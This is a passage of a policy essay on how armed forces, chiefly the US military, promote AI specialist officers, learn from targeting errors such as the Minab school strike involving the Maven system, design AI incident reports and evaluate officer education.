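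Captain Nathaniel Fairbank, a graduate of the programme, reported for the Modern War Institute that the Army promoted only four of seven scholars to major on time, although more than 80 percent of captains normally succeed. It had spent over $350,000 on each of them. Fairbank denies that the result was a statistical anomaly, but seven officers are too few to be sure. If each had an 80 percent chance, the probability that four or fewer would succeed is

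1 − (0.8⁷ + 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2²) ≈ 0.15

or about one in seven.

Fairbank's explanation is more convincing than the statistic. The promotion board meets about four and a half years after an officer becomes a captain. The programme takes four years, the captains' course takes six months, and a required job such as company command takes at least a year. Together these take at least five and a half years, about a year more than the officer has before the board meets.

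The rating system also holds the scholars back, even when nobody on the promotion board is hostile to AI. A senior officer may give the top rating to no more than half of the people he or she rates, and promotion to major typically requires at least three top ratings. The scholars earn none in graduate school, and afterwards they all compete with each other for them in Pittsburgh.

Fairbank suggests sending officers to the captains' course before graduate school and letting them leave Pittsburgh after a year, as he did. The Army could also consider scholars for promotion alongside several year groups, which it is already trying with doctors and dentists. The logistics branch, under Lieutenant General Michelle Donahue, has gone further. It counts data engineering and analysis jobs towards promotion from captain to lieutenant colonel, which attracted two scholars from other branches, an engineer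 and an infantryman. Donahue's change is the closest in this record to what Moffett did, because a senior officer in an established branch changed what counts as a good career.

### AI officers, executives and a new command

On 31 October 2025 the Army created a specialty, 49B, for AI and machine-learning officers. Serving officers could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026, and those selected were to change specialty by 1 October, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025). The Army did not make clear how many officers it wanted. The selected officers will receive graduate-level training and will build, deploy and maintain AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). The announcement mentions faster decisions, better logistics and support for robots, but not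 testing whether a system works or advising a commander to stop using it.

Space operations show how long a specialty can take to mature. The Army has had space officers since 1999, but it borrowed enlisted soldiers from other branches and often lost their experience when they went back. It added the first permanent enlisted members only in 2026, choosing more than 600 from nearly 3,000 applicants (Military Times, *US Army transfers 600 enlisted soldiers to Space Operations Branch*, 2026). Specialist fields can also shrink. A 2026 personnel message reproduced on the site *Army National Guard AGR Jobs* offers transfers to officers in force management, simulation and acquisition as part of planned reductions.

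The Army has also recruited from industry. It commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve in June 2025, in a unit called Detachment 201, and added three more on 10 June 2026 (MeriTalk's *Army Commissions 3 More Tech Executives Into Executive Innovation Corps*). They serve part time and keep their civilian careers. The first group included executives from Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, and OpenAI, whose models are on GenAI.mil. These officers can tell a general what is technically possible, but they are poorly placed to question a product that their employer or its rival sells. Keeping them out of individual contracts would solve only part of the problem, because the group has also advised on strategy for autonomous systems, which affects what the Army buys later.

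The Army also has a less publicised plan to commission more civilians with a few years' experience in technology as lieutenants and captains, mostly for operational units. Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers by letting some join* reports that direct commissions typically number fewer than 50 a year, mainly for doctors, lawyers and chaplains. The plan may do more for ordinary units, because a former engineer who works in a brigade headquarters every day can notice a bad data feed that a visiting executive would probably miss.

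The largest plan is the Autonomous Warfare Command, a proposed four-star headquarters for drones and robots across the services. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and promised career paths for "autonomous warfighters" (Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026)). The project's leaders were to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and are to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026)).

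It is unclear whether Congress must authorise the command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it without new legislation, though the Senate must confirm its commander and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need a law. Vincent, however, reports that the command itself needs congressional authorisation, and support in Congress looked doubtful in early December (Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*). A lieutenant considering a career in robotics therefore can't yet be sure who will oversee the field.

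### A specialist corps or knowledge in every command track

Specialists can spend whole careers on AI and keep up with it, but commanders may ignore them. Suppose a 49B captain warns, an hour before an attack, that a target classifier has never been tested in snow. The captain has never commanded anyone, and the operations officer is a lieutenant colonel with two combat tours. If AI officers can't rise to senior rank, everyone in the room also knows that the captain will never have a say in their careers.

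Teaching officers in every command track about AI avoids this, but their knowledge may be shallow. A brigade commander who took a short course six years ago hears from a vendor that the classifier is 95 percent accurate. The commander may not think to ask about false alarms or whether the vendor chose the test images, which leaves the vendor's engineer as the only technical expert present.

There are too few specialists to rely on them alone. The AI Scholars programme takes about 20 officers a year, far fewer than the Army's staff college. Williams cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's view that an AI workforce needs "much more than highly educated, deep technical experts". Air Force Materiel Command plans both basic AI knowledge for all roles and separate career tracks for technical posts (ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*).

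The US Navy trains the officers who will command its nuclear submarines as nuclear engineers. Britain's navy leaves the reactor mainly to specialist engineers and gives command to officers trained in tactics. Neither navy has had a reactor meltdown at sea, so both arrangements can work when the training is long and the engineers have real authority. But few armed forces will spend as much time on AI training, and software changes far more between updates than a reactor does between refits.

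One reasonable way to divide the expertise is to require every commander to pass a practical test in questioning an AI system, and to put a specialist in each headquarters that approves targets. The specialist should be able to speak to the commander directly. Someone outside the programme that supplies the system should write the specialist's evaluation. Otherwise, a specialist who finds a serious fault will be criticising the person who controls their next promotion.

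### What to look for in promotion data

In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force selected 2,447 of the 3,030 officers it considered for promotion to major, or 81 percent (*Air Force releases field grade officer promotions*, 2026). The rate was 77 percent in air operations and special warfare, 85 percent in information warfare, and 83 percent in force modernisation, which includes many engineers. Technical officers seem to do well at this stage. But officers compete within their own categories, so the rates partly reflect how many majors the Air Force needs in each. And even a force that reliably promotes engineers to major may choose nearly all its senior commanders from among its pilots.

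| What to count | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion rates of AI specialists and of similar officers | A gap that lasts over several boards | One board considers too few specialists |
| Commands held by former specialists | Many become majors, but few command battalions | Some prefer technical work |
| First job after an AI course | Most graduates go to posts that don't use it | Job titles may not match the work |
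| Departures when required service ends | The best-rated people leave first | Industry pay would attract some anyway |
| Careers of officers who rejected or halted a system | They do worse than officers who fielded one | Some halts were mistakes |

If the scholars' true promotion rate were 60 percent instead of the usual 80, an analyst would need data on about 36 of them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Getting that many probably means combining three years of promotion boards. The departure figures will soon be more informative, because the scholars' service obligations start to expire in 2027. In 2024 the median starting salary for graduates of one Carnegie Mellon programme that scholars attend was $150,000.

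The last row of the table is the most important for oversight and the hardest to fill in, because personnel files rarely record an officer's decision not to use a system. A force would have to start recording these decisions.

The Government Accountability Office's *Military Officers* (2023) reports that in 2020 the Pentagon ordered the military departments to emphasise experience in the Indo-Pacific, and every service drafted instructions for its promotion boards to do so. The Pentagon could do the same for AI, and boards would probably respond, but the instructions would reward an officer for having held an AI job, whether or not the officer did it well.

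A test would be more informative. From February 2027, colonels and Navy captains competing for their first star will take a new one, the Pentagon's Joint Warfighter Evaluation. Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) cites figures from internal plans obtained by Fox News that add up to about 2,800 officers. They will face written problems, wargames or both, and some versions include an AI opponent. The Pentagon hasn't decided how much the results will count. If the test also gave each officer an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, promotion boards would learn which officers know when to overrule it, and ambitious colonels would have a reason to practise.

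### When adoption is all that counts

Promotion rewards can also make oversight worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job includes several tasks and the employer rewards only those that are easy to measure, people neglect the rest. It is easy to count the AI systems a unit has fielded but almost impossible to see an accident that a month of testing prevented, so promoting officers for what is easy to measure could lead them to neglect testing.

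Suppose two colonels each receive ten new systems, three of which have serious faults. One fields all ten, while the other tests them, finds the faults and fields seven. A promotion board that counts systems fielded will prefer the first colonel, who may well have moved to another post before anything goes wrong.

Recent American policy leans towards this kind of counting. A July 2025 memo from Hegseth stated that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", and colonels and Navy captains gained the power to buy and test small drones (Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*). In November 2025 he reorganised weapons buying to reward timely delivery and penalise delay (Mondaq's *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives To Transform Acquisition Process And Defense Industrial Base*). There is good reason for haste, since American procurement is notoriously slow and troops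 can die because a useful system arrives late. But under these rules, an officer who delays a system to investigate a fault has to explain the delay, even though fielding it on time would need no explanation unless it failed.

Replicator, begun in 2023 under the previous administration, aimed for thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some of the drones were unfinished or still concepts when the programme selected them, and that software often failed to identify targets in exercises. The programme still missed its target. Early purchases can help a company finish a product, and nobody has shown that the deadline caused the bad choices. But when a goal is set as a quantity and a date, nobody gets credit for rejecting a weak system.

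In a letter of 19 October 2026, the leaders of the Autonomous Warfare Command project promised that "evidence will decide outcomes", with exercises and combat results determining which systems expand and which end (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own career fields and the authority to run operational tests. Officers who judge robots could then depend for promotion on a command whose purpose is to field them.

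The command that fields a system shouldn't control its testers' evaluations or promotions. Officers who field systems should have a short record of what they accepted, restricted and rejected, and why, and someone should compare those decisions with the systems' later performance before the next promotion board. The comparison should count good systems rejected as well as bad ones accepted, and it should continue after the officer moves to another post, since many faults will appear only then.

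## Learning from accidents and combat

A record of what an officer accepted or rejected helps a promotion board, but the rest of the force benefits only if someone works out why a decision went wrong and changes a manual, a course or the software. Researchers call this organisational learning, a change in what an organisation does that comes from experience and continues after the people who had that experience leave. Most NATO forces now have permanent offices for this, with mixed results.

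### From an observation to a lesson

Dyson's *The Military as a Learning Organisation* sets out the steps NATO recommends for learning from a problem. Suppose an analyst notices and records that a classifier keeps labelling buses as missile launchers at dusk. A lessons staff looks for the cause, perhaps that the developer trained the classifier mostly on daytime images, and recommends a remedy and someone to carry it out. NATO calls this a "lesson identified". It becomes a "lesson learned" only after senior officers endorse it and assign the work, the developer retrains the classifier, and someone checks that the new version makes fewer such mistakes. The staff then sends the lesson to everyone who needs it.

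The observation can get lost at any of these steps. The check is probably the easiest to skip, because by then everyone involved believes they have solved the problem.

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris distinguished two levels of learning. Single-loop learning corrects an error without changing the thinking behind it, as when a force retrains the classifier on images taken at dusk. Double-loop learning questions that thinking, which here would mean asking whether a label from one camera is enough to put a vehicle on a target list. Most faults need only single-loop learning, and a force that reopened every assumption after every fault would get little done. But if accidents continue despite repeated corrections, the assumption is probably wrong. Argyris, whom Dyson cites, argues that senior people find this hard to accept because they have succeeded so often that they have little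 practice in failing, and they tend to defend the methods they know best.

### Malaya and Vietnam

The best-known study of military learning is John Nagl's *Learning to Eat Soup with a Knife* (2002). Nagl, an American officer who later helped write his army's counterinsurgency manual, compared the British campaign against communist guerrillas in Malaya (1948–60) with the American war in Vietnam. The British began with large jungle sweeps that found few guerrillas, then switched to small patrols guided by police intelligence. They also set up a jungle warfare school and put what worked into a manual. American units in Vietnam tried promising methods too, such as having Marine squads live in villages with local militia, but US Army commanders kept to large operations and heavy firepower. Nagl attributes the difference to culture. The British Army was used to small colonial wars and let junior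 officers experiment, while the US Army saw its job as destroying other armies.

Critics object that the wars in Malaya and Vietnam were too different for the comparison to be valid. Britain governed Malaya, the guerrillas came mostly from the ethnic Chinese minority, and no neighbouring state supplied them on any scale. The historian Karl Hack argues that Britain had largely turned the campaign in its favour by 1952 through coercion, above all by moving about half a million rural Chinese into guarded settlements. In Vietnam the Americans also faced North Vietnam's regular divisions, which a squad posted in a village could not stop. Andrew Birtle, an Army historian, reread a 1966 Army study that Nagl and others treat as a rejected plan for fighting the war differently, and found that it too called for large operations against the enemy's main units.

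Nagl's account of how the British spread new methods holds up against much of this criticism. His claim that learning decided the outcome is weaker, because an army can win without learning much, and learning well does not guarantee victory. The British Army also failed to keep what it had learned. It went into Iraq and Afghanistan with a reputation for counterinsurgency but struggled badly in both.

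### Lessons offices and telephone calls

In *Transformation in Contact* (2011), Robert Foley, Stuart Griffin and Helen McCartney compared how the American and British armies learned in those two wars. The Americans had run a Center for Army Lessons Learned since 1985, while the British had no single organisation that connected lessons to doctrine, training and education. The three historians trace many early failures to that gap. They also stress that soldiers won't report honestly unless they believe the army takes the system seriously.

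Catignani (2012), in *'Getting COIN' at the Tactical Level in Afghanistan*, found that British Army units in the field had adapted, but that the Army had not made their adaptations part of how it trained and fought. The Army reorganised in late 2009 to put itself on a war footing for Afghanistan, but its new offices soon had more information than they could use, and one held hundreds of unprocessed observations. Staff at the college for rising majors and lieutenant colonels turned down free copies of the Army's counterinsurgency manual because their course covered operations involving all the services.

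Officers preparing to deploy therefore telephoned friends who had just come back. They got current advice quickly, but most of it was about how to survive the next six months, and it was lost when the friend changed jobs. Dyson calls this an "adaptation trap", in which individuals and units learn but the organisation doesn't. By late 2011, three years before British combat operations ended, units were returning to conventional training, and some soldiers said they were relieved. Sangar, in *The pitfalls of learning from historical experience*, found that even the Army's own past gave it no clear guidance, because the lessons officers drew from the Anglo-Afghan wars contradicted those they drew from campaigns after 1945.

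Researchers disagree about whether formal systems are worth the effort. Dyson reports that Theo Farrell thinks they reinforce existing routines and that Adam Grissom thinks they can do little more than gather information. But Raphael Marcus found that the Israeli military turned changes in the field into changes in doctrine and training fairly smoothly. Dyson thinks it is too early to give up on permanent lessons offices, which most NATO members have had only since the early 2000s. A later project by Dyson and John Tull, summarised in the University of Greenwich's *Learning under fire* (2025), found that the main difficulty is putting lessons into practice after they have been analysed. They recommend structured handovers between people who have the experience and people who need it.

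Formal and informal learning also depend on each other. Interviews with 17 officials in the American, British, French and Canadian forces suggest that lessons offices tend to pick lessons recommended by experts they know and trust. This could be a problem for AI, because an office may well know the vendor's engineer but not the sergeant who noticed the fault. Advice from friends about software also goes out of date faster than other advice. A tip about a classifier may be wrong after the next update, while a tip about how the enemy lays mines might be good for a year.

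### Learning the right thing

In *Dying to Learn* (2021), Michael Hunzeker asks why the German army, unlike the British and French armies, had fully developed and adopted the best available tactics on the Western Front by the end of the First World War. He credits three features of its organisation. Commanders at the front had some, but not complete, freedom to experiment. Officers who had not invented the new methods assessed them independently. The army also controlled training centrally, so it could teach the methods that passed to every division.

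In *Learning to Fight* (2017), Aimée Fox judges the British more favourably, describing an army that learned simultaneously through pamphlets, schools, civilian experts and personal contacts. Germany also lost the war. Its army had learned how to attack much better than it had learned to judge whether an attack was worthwhile, and its 1918 offensives used excellent assault tactics to take a great deal of ground that did not help it win.

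Change can also make a force worse. In *Dangerous Changes* (2022), Kendrick Kuo argues that this is most likely when a force's commitments grow while its resources shrink, because it then cuts old capabilities to fund a new one before anyone knows whether the new one works. His case is the British Army between the world wars, which developed advanced ideas about tanks but neglected the infantry and artillery needed to support them. In North Africa, German anti-tank guns destroyed many British tanks that attacked without that support.

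These studies suggest that forces adopting AI should let units experiment, have outsiders judge the results, and use schools and manuals to spread the methods that pass. A force should also keep the old method until the new one has been shown to work under conditions like those of war. The studies mostly concern tactics, which soldiers can see working or failing, whereas a targeting staff may never find out that it chose the wrong building.

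### The corps that learned to target faster

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose units deploy at short notice, has probably done more than any other formation to learn how to use AI. Its exercise series, Scarlet Dragon, began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement and now takes place three times a year, according to the US Department of War.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps used these exercises to develop the Maven Smart System. Soldiers practised finding, identifying, choosing and striking targets, first in simulations and finally with live rounds against practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so soldiers soon tried each new version. At least 21 companies took part, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the software and noted what annoyed them. One soldier said early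 on that AI for artillery didn't work. The programme sometimes gave two companies the same task to compare their solutions.

By 2024 the corps could match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is widely considered the most efficient in American history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with the more than 2,000 who supported the 2003 cell. C4ISRNET reports that the corps can now pass a target from one system to another in under a minute.

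It is harder to tell whether the corps also became more accurate. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Still, when soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, they worked with the developers to improve it, and operators sometimes switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped, a good example of calibrated reliance. A separate contractor also tested the software continuously. But Probasco gives no error rates, and the comparison with 2003 is between an exercise and a war.

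The few public figures on Maven's accuracy are not encouraging. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) puts it at roughly 60 percent for identifying objects. In 2024 Bloomberg reported a similar figure for tanks, compared with 84 percent for the corps' own soldiers, and said that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. People therefore have to catch a lot of mistakes, although the figures don't mean that four strikes in ten would hit the wrong thing, because identification is only one step towards a strike.

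Army leaders want units that can make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. That is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split the decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if a second person had to check each one independently.

Exercises of this kind also leave out a common source of error, outdated target information. A practice target on a firing range is valid because somebody put it there, whereas a real building may have become a clinic since it was last photographed. Staff will learn to look for such changes only if the organisers include some out-of-date targets and count how many go unnoticed.

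The corps' methods spread partly because people moved. Kurilla went on to lead US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, and brought with him an approach that used parts of Maven. A general can fairly easily bring a preference for speed to a new headquarters, but the habit of switching off a bad algorithm belonged to particular soldiers, and nobody has shown that it spread to Centcom. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general praised how the original Maven team managed its contracts, but urged the team to write down its procedures.

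### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but anonymous officials involved in it described the findings to Bloomberg, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The details may change if the Pentagon releases the report.

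The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had separate entrances and was walled off from the compound, and that by 2018 it had a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility almost seven years later, when staff entered it into Maven along with other potential targets.

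Centcom was preparing to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Target-list work that had once taken hours now took minutes. Some of the staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the investigators could not say why. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such a review was not required, and the officials are unsure whether it would have caught the mistake.

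More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether a human had verified the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads Centcom, has said humans make the final decision on what to strike, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI, because people had supplied the stale data. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault.

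Even if all of this is true, Maven could still have contributed to the deaths. People who believe that the software checks the age of the intelligence have less reason to check it themselves. The final human decision then depended on the accuracy of a file that each person assumed someone or something else had verified.

In NATO's steps, the force made the right observation in 2019 but lost it before anyone could act on it. Part of Kuo's warning also applies, because Centcom came to depend on a new capability while the Pentagon was cutting an older safeguard, although nobody has suggested that it cut the safeguard to pay for Maven.

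Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that reviews the intelligence again and looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible correction, but it could strengthen the habit that did the damage. Suppose ten targets on a list are out of date and people catch 80 percent of them, leaving two. Software that independently catches 70 percent of the rest would reduce the expected number to 0.6. But if the staff relax because of the software and catch only 10 percent, an expected 2.7 outdated targets will get through, more than the two that got through without the software. Centcom can find out which is happening by planting outdated targets and scoring the people and the software separately.

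The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, so staff officers could not have decided alone whether a headquarters should prepare 1,000 targets for one day if it can't verify them all. But they could have told their superiors how many of the targets nobody had recently checked.

### What the Pentagon published

Very little of this came from the Pentagon. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the attack. By September, officials said the main investigation had been all but complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Centcom did hold a symposium on civilian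 harm that month with technical experts and some allies. United Nations investigators had published their own findings in September, including that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

A provision in the House defence bill would make the Pentagon give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on. Because the 30 days might never start, a fixed date would work better. Until the report comes out, an instructor who wants to teach majors about the worst known targeting error of the war has to rely on newspaper reports.

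### Learning from below in Ukraine

Ukraine has adapted faster than most forces, and much of the change has come from volunteers, engineers and front-line soldiers. Kahn and colleagues list Delta, GisArta and Kropyva as decision-support systems that Ukrainian forces use to combine and search battlefield data. Volunteers and small groups of engineers built early versions of such tools after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and soldiers adopted them before the defence ministry did. The government formally approved Delta only in 2023. When Russian jamming defeats a drone model, front-line units often tell the manufacturer within days, and the manufacturer changes the next batch.

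This closeness can also teach people when not to use AI. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Matviyuk has repeatedly had to reconsider how much AI to put in the company's drones. Makers of other products might give different figures, but few Western suppliers get such clear feedback from combat so often.

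The weakness of learning from below is that one brigade may solve a problem that the brigade beside it still has. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, argued in *Russia's Adaptation Advantage* (2024) that Ukraine was better at this kind of learning, while Russia was slower to start because its officers disliked reporting failure to their superiors. But once Russia's leaders accepted a lesson, he argued, they were better at spreading it across the whole force and the arms industry. Both points fit Hunzeker's account, in which armies need freedom at the front as well as central control of training.

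Ukraine has since tried to reward results directly. A government scheme gives units points for hits they can prove on video, and they can exchange the points for drones and other equipment. The videos are much better evidence than written claims, and they show which weapons work. But a unit earns nothing for correctly leaving a vehicle alone, so the scheme produces little information about false alarms.

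### What an AI incident report must hold

Investigators can examine an aircraft's wreckage months after a crash, but by the time they look into a bad AI recommendation, the developer may have replaced the model and the database may have changed. In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal, the defence analyst Branko Ruzic therefore argues that contracts should require permanent, unalterable logs of what the sensors and the model took in, and that forces should decide in advance how to preserve the data. Investigators also need a record of what the officer saw and did.

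| What to record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Version of every model, the settings and the date of the last update | Whether other units are running the same fault |
| The data behind the recommendation, with the age of each item | Whether the system misread good data or correctly read old data |
| The advice exactly as it appeared, including scores, warnings and blank fields | What the officer could have known |
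| When the advice appeared, when the officer decided, and who or what set the deadline | Whether there was time to check |
| The officer's own view beforehand, the sources opened and the questions asked | Whether anyone checked, and against what |
| The outcome, and how anyone knows it | Whether the mistake is certain or only suspected |

The first row is hard to fill in because one recommendation may depend on several models from different companies, each with its own updates. According to Military Times, Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications.

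The software should save most of this automatically, because a tired major won't remember whether a decision took 20 seconds or 90. But a log can show that someone opened an image, not that they looked at it, so the report also needs a short interview, preferably within a day.

Units should file the same report when someone stops a bad strike in time or rejects a recommendation that turns out to be right. Near misses are more common than disasters and less painful to discuss. If a force reports only the errors that killed people, it will also learn almost nothing about algorithm aversion.

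Analysts need to compare reports of errors with a random sample of ordinary decisions, because the reports alone can't show whether a habit makes errors more likely. Suppose a force collects 40 cases in which officers accepted wrong advice, and in 30 of them the officer took less than ten seconds. If three quarters of all acceptances are that quick, the quick ones are wrong no more often than the slow ones. If only a quarter are that quick, the quick ones are nine times as likely to be wrong.

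### Secrecy and blame

Armed forces have good reasons to keep such reports secret. An enemy who reads what fooled a classifier can learn how to fool it again. Publishing names can also put people in danger. NDTV's *"Will Find You"* (2026) reports that in November an Iranian embassy threatened two American naval officers whom it accused of ordering the Minab launch.

Secrecy also keeps lessons from people on the same side. Before deploying, one British battalion's second-in-command could not talk on a secure line to his counterpart in Afghanistan, so he had to rely on veiled hints or wait for a courier. A force can reduce this problem by writing two versions of each report. The full version stays secret, while a one-page version without names, places or exact weaknesses goes to every unit and school that uses the system. An enemy would learn very little from a summary such as "The database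 was years out of date and nobody checked a recent image."

Fear of blame is harder to deal with, because it stops people from writing the report at all. Dyson's remedy is psychological safety, the belief that one can admit a mistake or criticise a plan without being punished. He complains that NATO's handbook on lessons mentions embarrassment and blame as obstacles but offers mainly technical guidance.

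The Army's inquiry into the deadliest attack on American troops in the Iran war shows how much can go wrong even after people speak up. AI was not involved. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to protect them. In sworn statements in the same report, soldiers said they had asked for a system to stop drones and that the Army had called it "not a priority" for the site (WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*). More than 50 of the report's nearly 400 pages are blank, and the readable parts contain little about how the Army should improve, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

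IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that an official told AP the inquiry covered only the facts and that looking for misconduct would have needed a different type of investigation. Separating fact-finding from misconduct investigations is a good principle, since people are more honest when their answers can't be used to convict them. But here the families got no accountability, and the readable pages contain few lessons for other units. A wounded major, Stephen Ramsbottom, has taken a whistleblower complaint to Congress and asked for an independent investigation (CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*).

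Aviation has handled this better. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two investigations. A safety board works to prevent the next crash, and it can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. A separate board gathers evidence that the public, the families and the courts can use. American civilian pilots can report smaller mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations, though not for crimes or accidents.

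A force could copy both arrangements for AI. The protection should cover a captain who accepted a bad recommendation after an honest check, but not one who falsified the log or knowingly struck civilians. The office that receives the reports should be independent of the command that fields the system, as the system's testers should be. The commander can encourage reporting by filing the first report, about his or her own mistake.

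If the arrangement works, the number of reported errors will probably rise sharply in the first year. If a general says this means the units have got worse, they will probably soon report fewer errors again.

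## Measuring whether the education works

A jump in reported errors can mean that units have become more careless or more honest about their mistakes, so a force can't judge its teaching by that number alone. It has to decide beforehand what a course should change and how to detect the change. Many trainers use a scheme that the American researcher Donald Kirkpatrick published in 1959, which separates students' satisfaction, their knowledge, their behaviour and the results for the organisation. The table adapts it to a course on AI.

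| What the school measures | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Graduates rate the course a year later | People can enjoy a course and learn little |
| Knowledge | A written question on false alarms | An officer may know the rule and not use it |
| Behaviour in exercises | The shares of wrong and right recommendations an officer accepts | The exercise may be easier than the job |
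| Results in units | The share of planted out-of-date targets a staff catches | Commanders, workload and software also affect it |

Officers can like a course and learn its material without applying it under pressure. A major might praise the course, calculate a false-alarm rate correctly in the examination and still accept a wrong target when a general is waiting on the phone.

### Opinions and examinations

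Much of the public evidence on staff colleges is opinion. The colleges survey their graduates extensively but generally don't publish the answers, so a team based at George Washington University ran its own small survey in early 2023. The U.S. Naval Institute published the results, which cover 45 Navy and 41 Marine Corps graduates, although the article elsewhere gives a total of 96. Most felt that staff college had prepared them for their current job, but a slight majority in each service felt unprepared for a major war.

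The team also interviewed six Navy captains and Marine colonels who lead such graduates. All six said that the college had prepared these officers for their jobs but not for high-end combat. Supervisors are probably better judges than the graduates themselves, at least of daily staff work, but both groups were guessing about a major war.

Examinations are an improvement only if they test the right thing. One Marine called the quizzes in the distance course "an exercise in rapid Ctrl-F searches and educated guesses". The Army War College's oral examination is much harder to pass by searching for keywords. *Oral Comprehensive Exams* (Hickey, Weigle and Woessner, 2024) found that grades on it correlate with course grades and that, of the six abilities the college wants graduates to have, strategic communication had the largest influence on them. This may be because communication matters a great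 deal to strategy, but examiners may also find it hard to separate a good argument from a good delivery, and the researchers acknowledge that grading is partly subjective. An oral examination can show that an officer can explain automation bias, but not that the officer resists it.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has complained for years that the Pentagon doesn't know how well its officer education works. GAO's *Professional Military Education* (2020) found that all the services' staff and war colleges met civilian accreditation standards. But the Pentagon's personnel office, which is supposed to oversee them, had no mission statement for officer education and no measures of its performance. Officials told the auditors that the office had unofficially handed much of this work to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

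The office's draft policy proposed measures including graduates' assignments and retention rates. These show where officers go next and whether they stay, but not what they can do. The draft also required each service to review its programmes every year, but didn't require it to send the reviews to the Pentagon. Officials said they didn't have enough people to read them.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not identify its AI workforce. So if a service reports that 5,000 people have finished an AI course, nobody can tell whether that is most of the people who need it or a small fraction.

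| What GAO recommended | Status in GAO's latest update |
|---|---|
| Officer education (2020): a mission statement | Open; the Pentagon had planned it for December 2025 |
| Officer education: performance measures, including costs | Open; planned for September 2026 |
| Officer education: regular reports from the services | Met in March 2023 |
| AI workforce (2023): make someone responsible for defining it | Open; planned for March 2027 |
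| AI workforce: a timeline for defining it | Open; the Pentagon planned to label AI jobs in its records by September 2026 |
| AI workforce: personnel plans that agree with each other | Partly met |

The Pentagon has carried out four of the 2020 audit's seven recommendations. Three of those four concern naval officers' places at other services' colleges, guidance for seminars without any naval officers, and standard cost data. These are worth having, but the two recommendations closest to the question of whether the education works are still open. On the AI workforce, the department had sent GAO nothing new by September 2025, more than a year after its action plan. Delay is a long-standing problem. In 2013 GAO had already asked for deadlines and cost estimates for acting on an earlier study of joint education.

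### From topics to outcomes

The Joint Chiefs of Staff have tried to fix part of this. Until 2020, a college had to show that it covered the required topics. Under outcomes-based military education, which replaced that rule, it must also show that its graduates have reached a set standard. RAND's *Making the Grade* (2021) describes the change as a move away from traditional measures such as curriculum content and hours of study.

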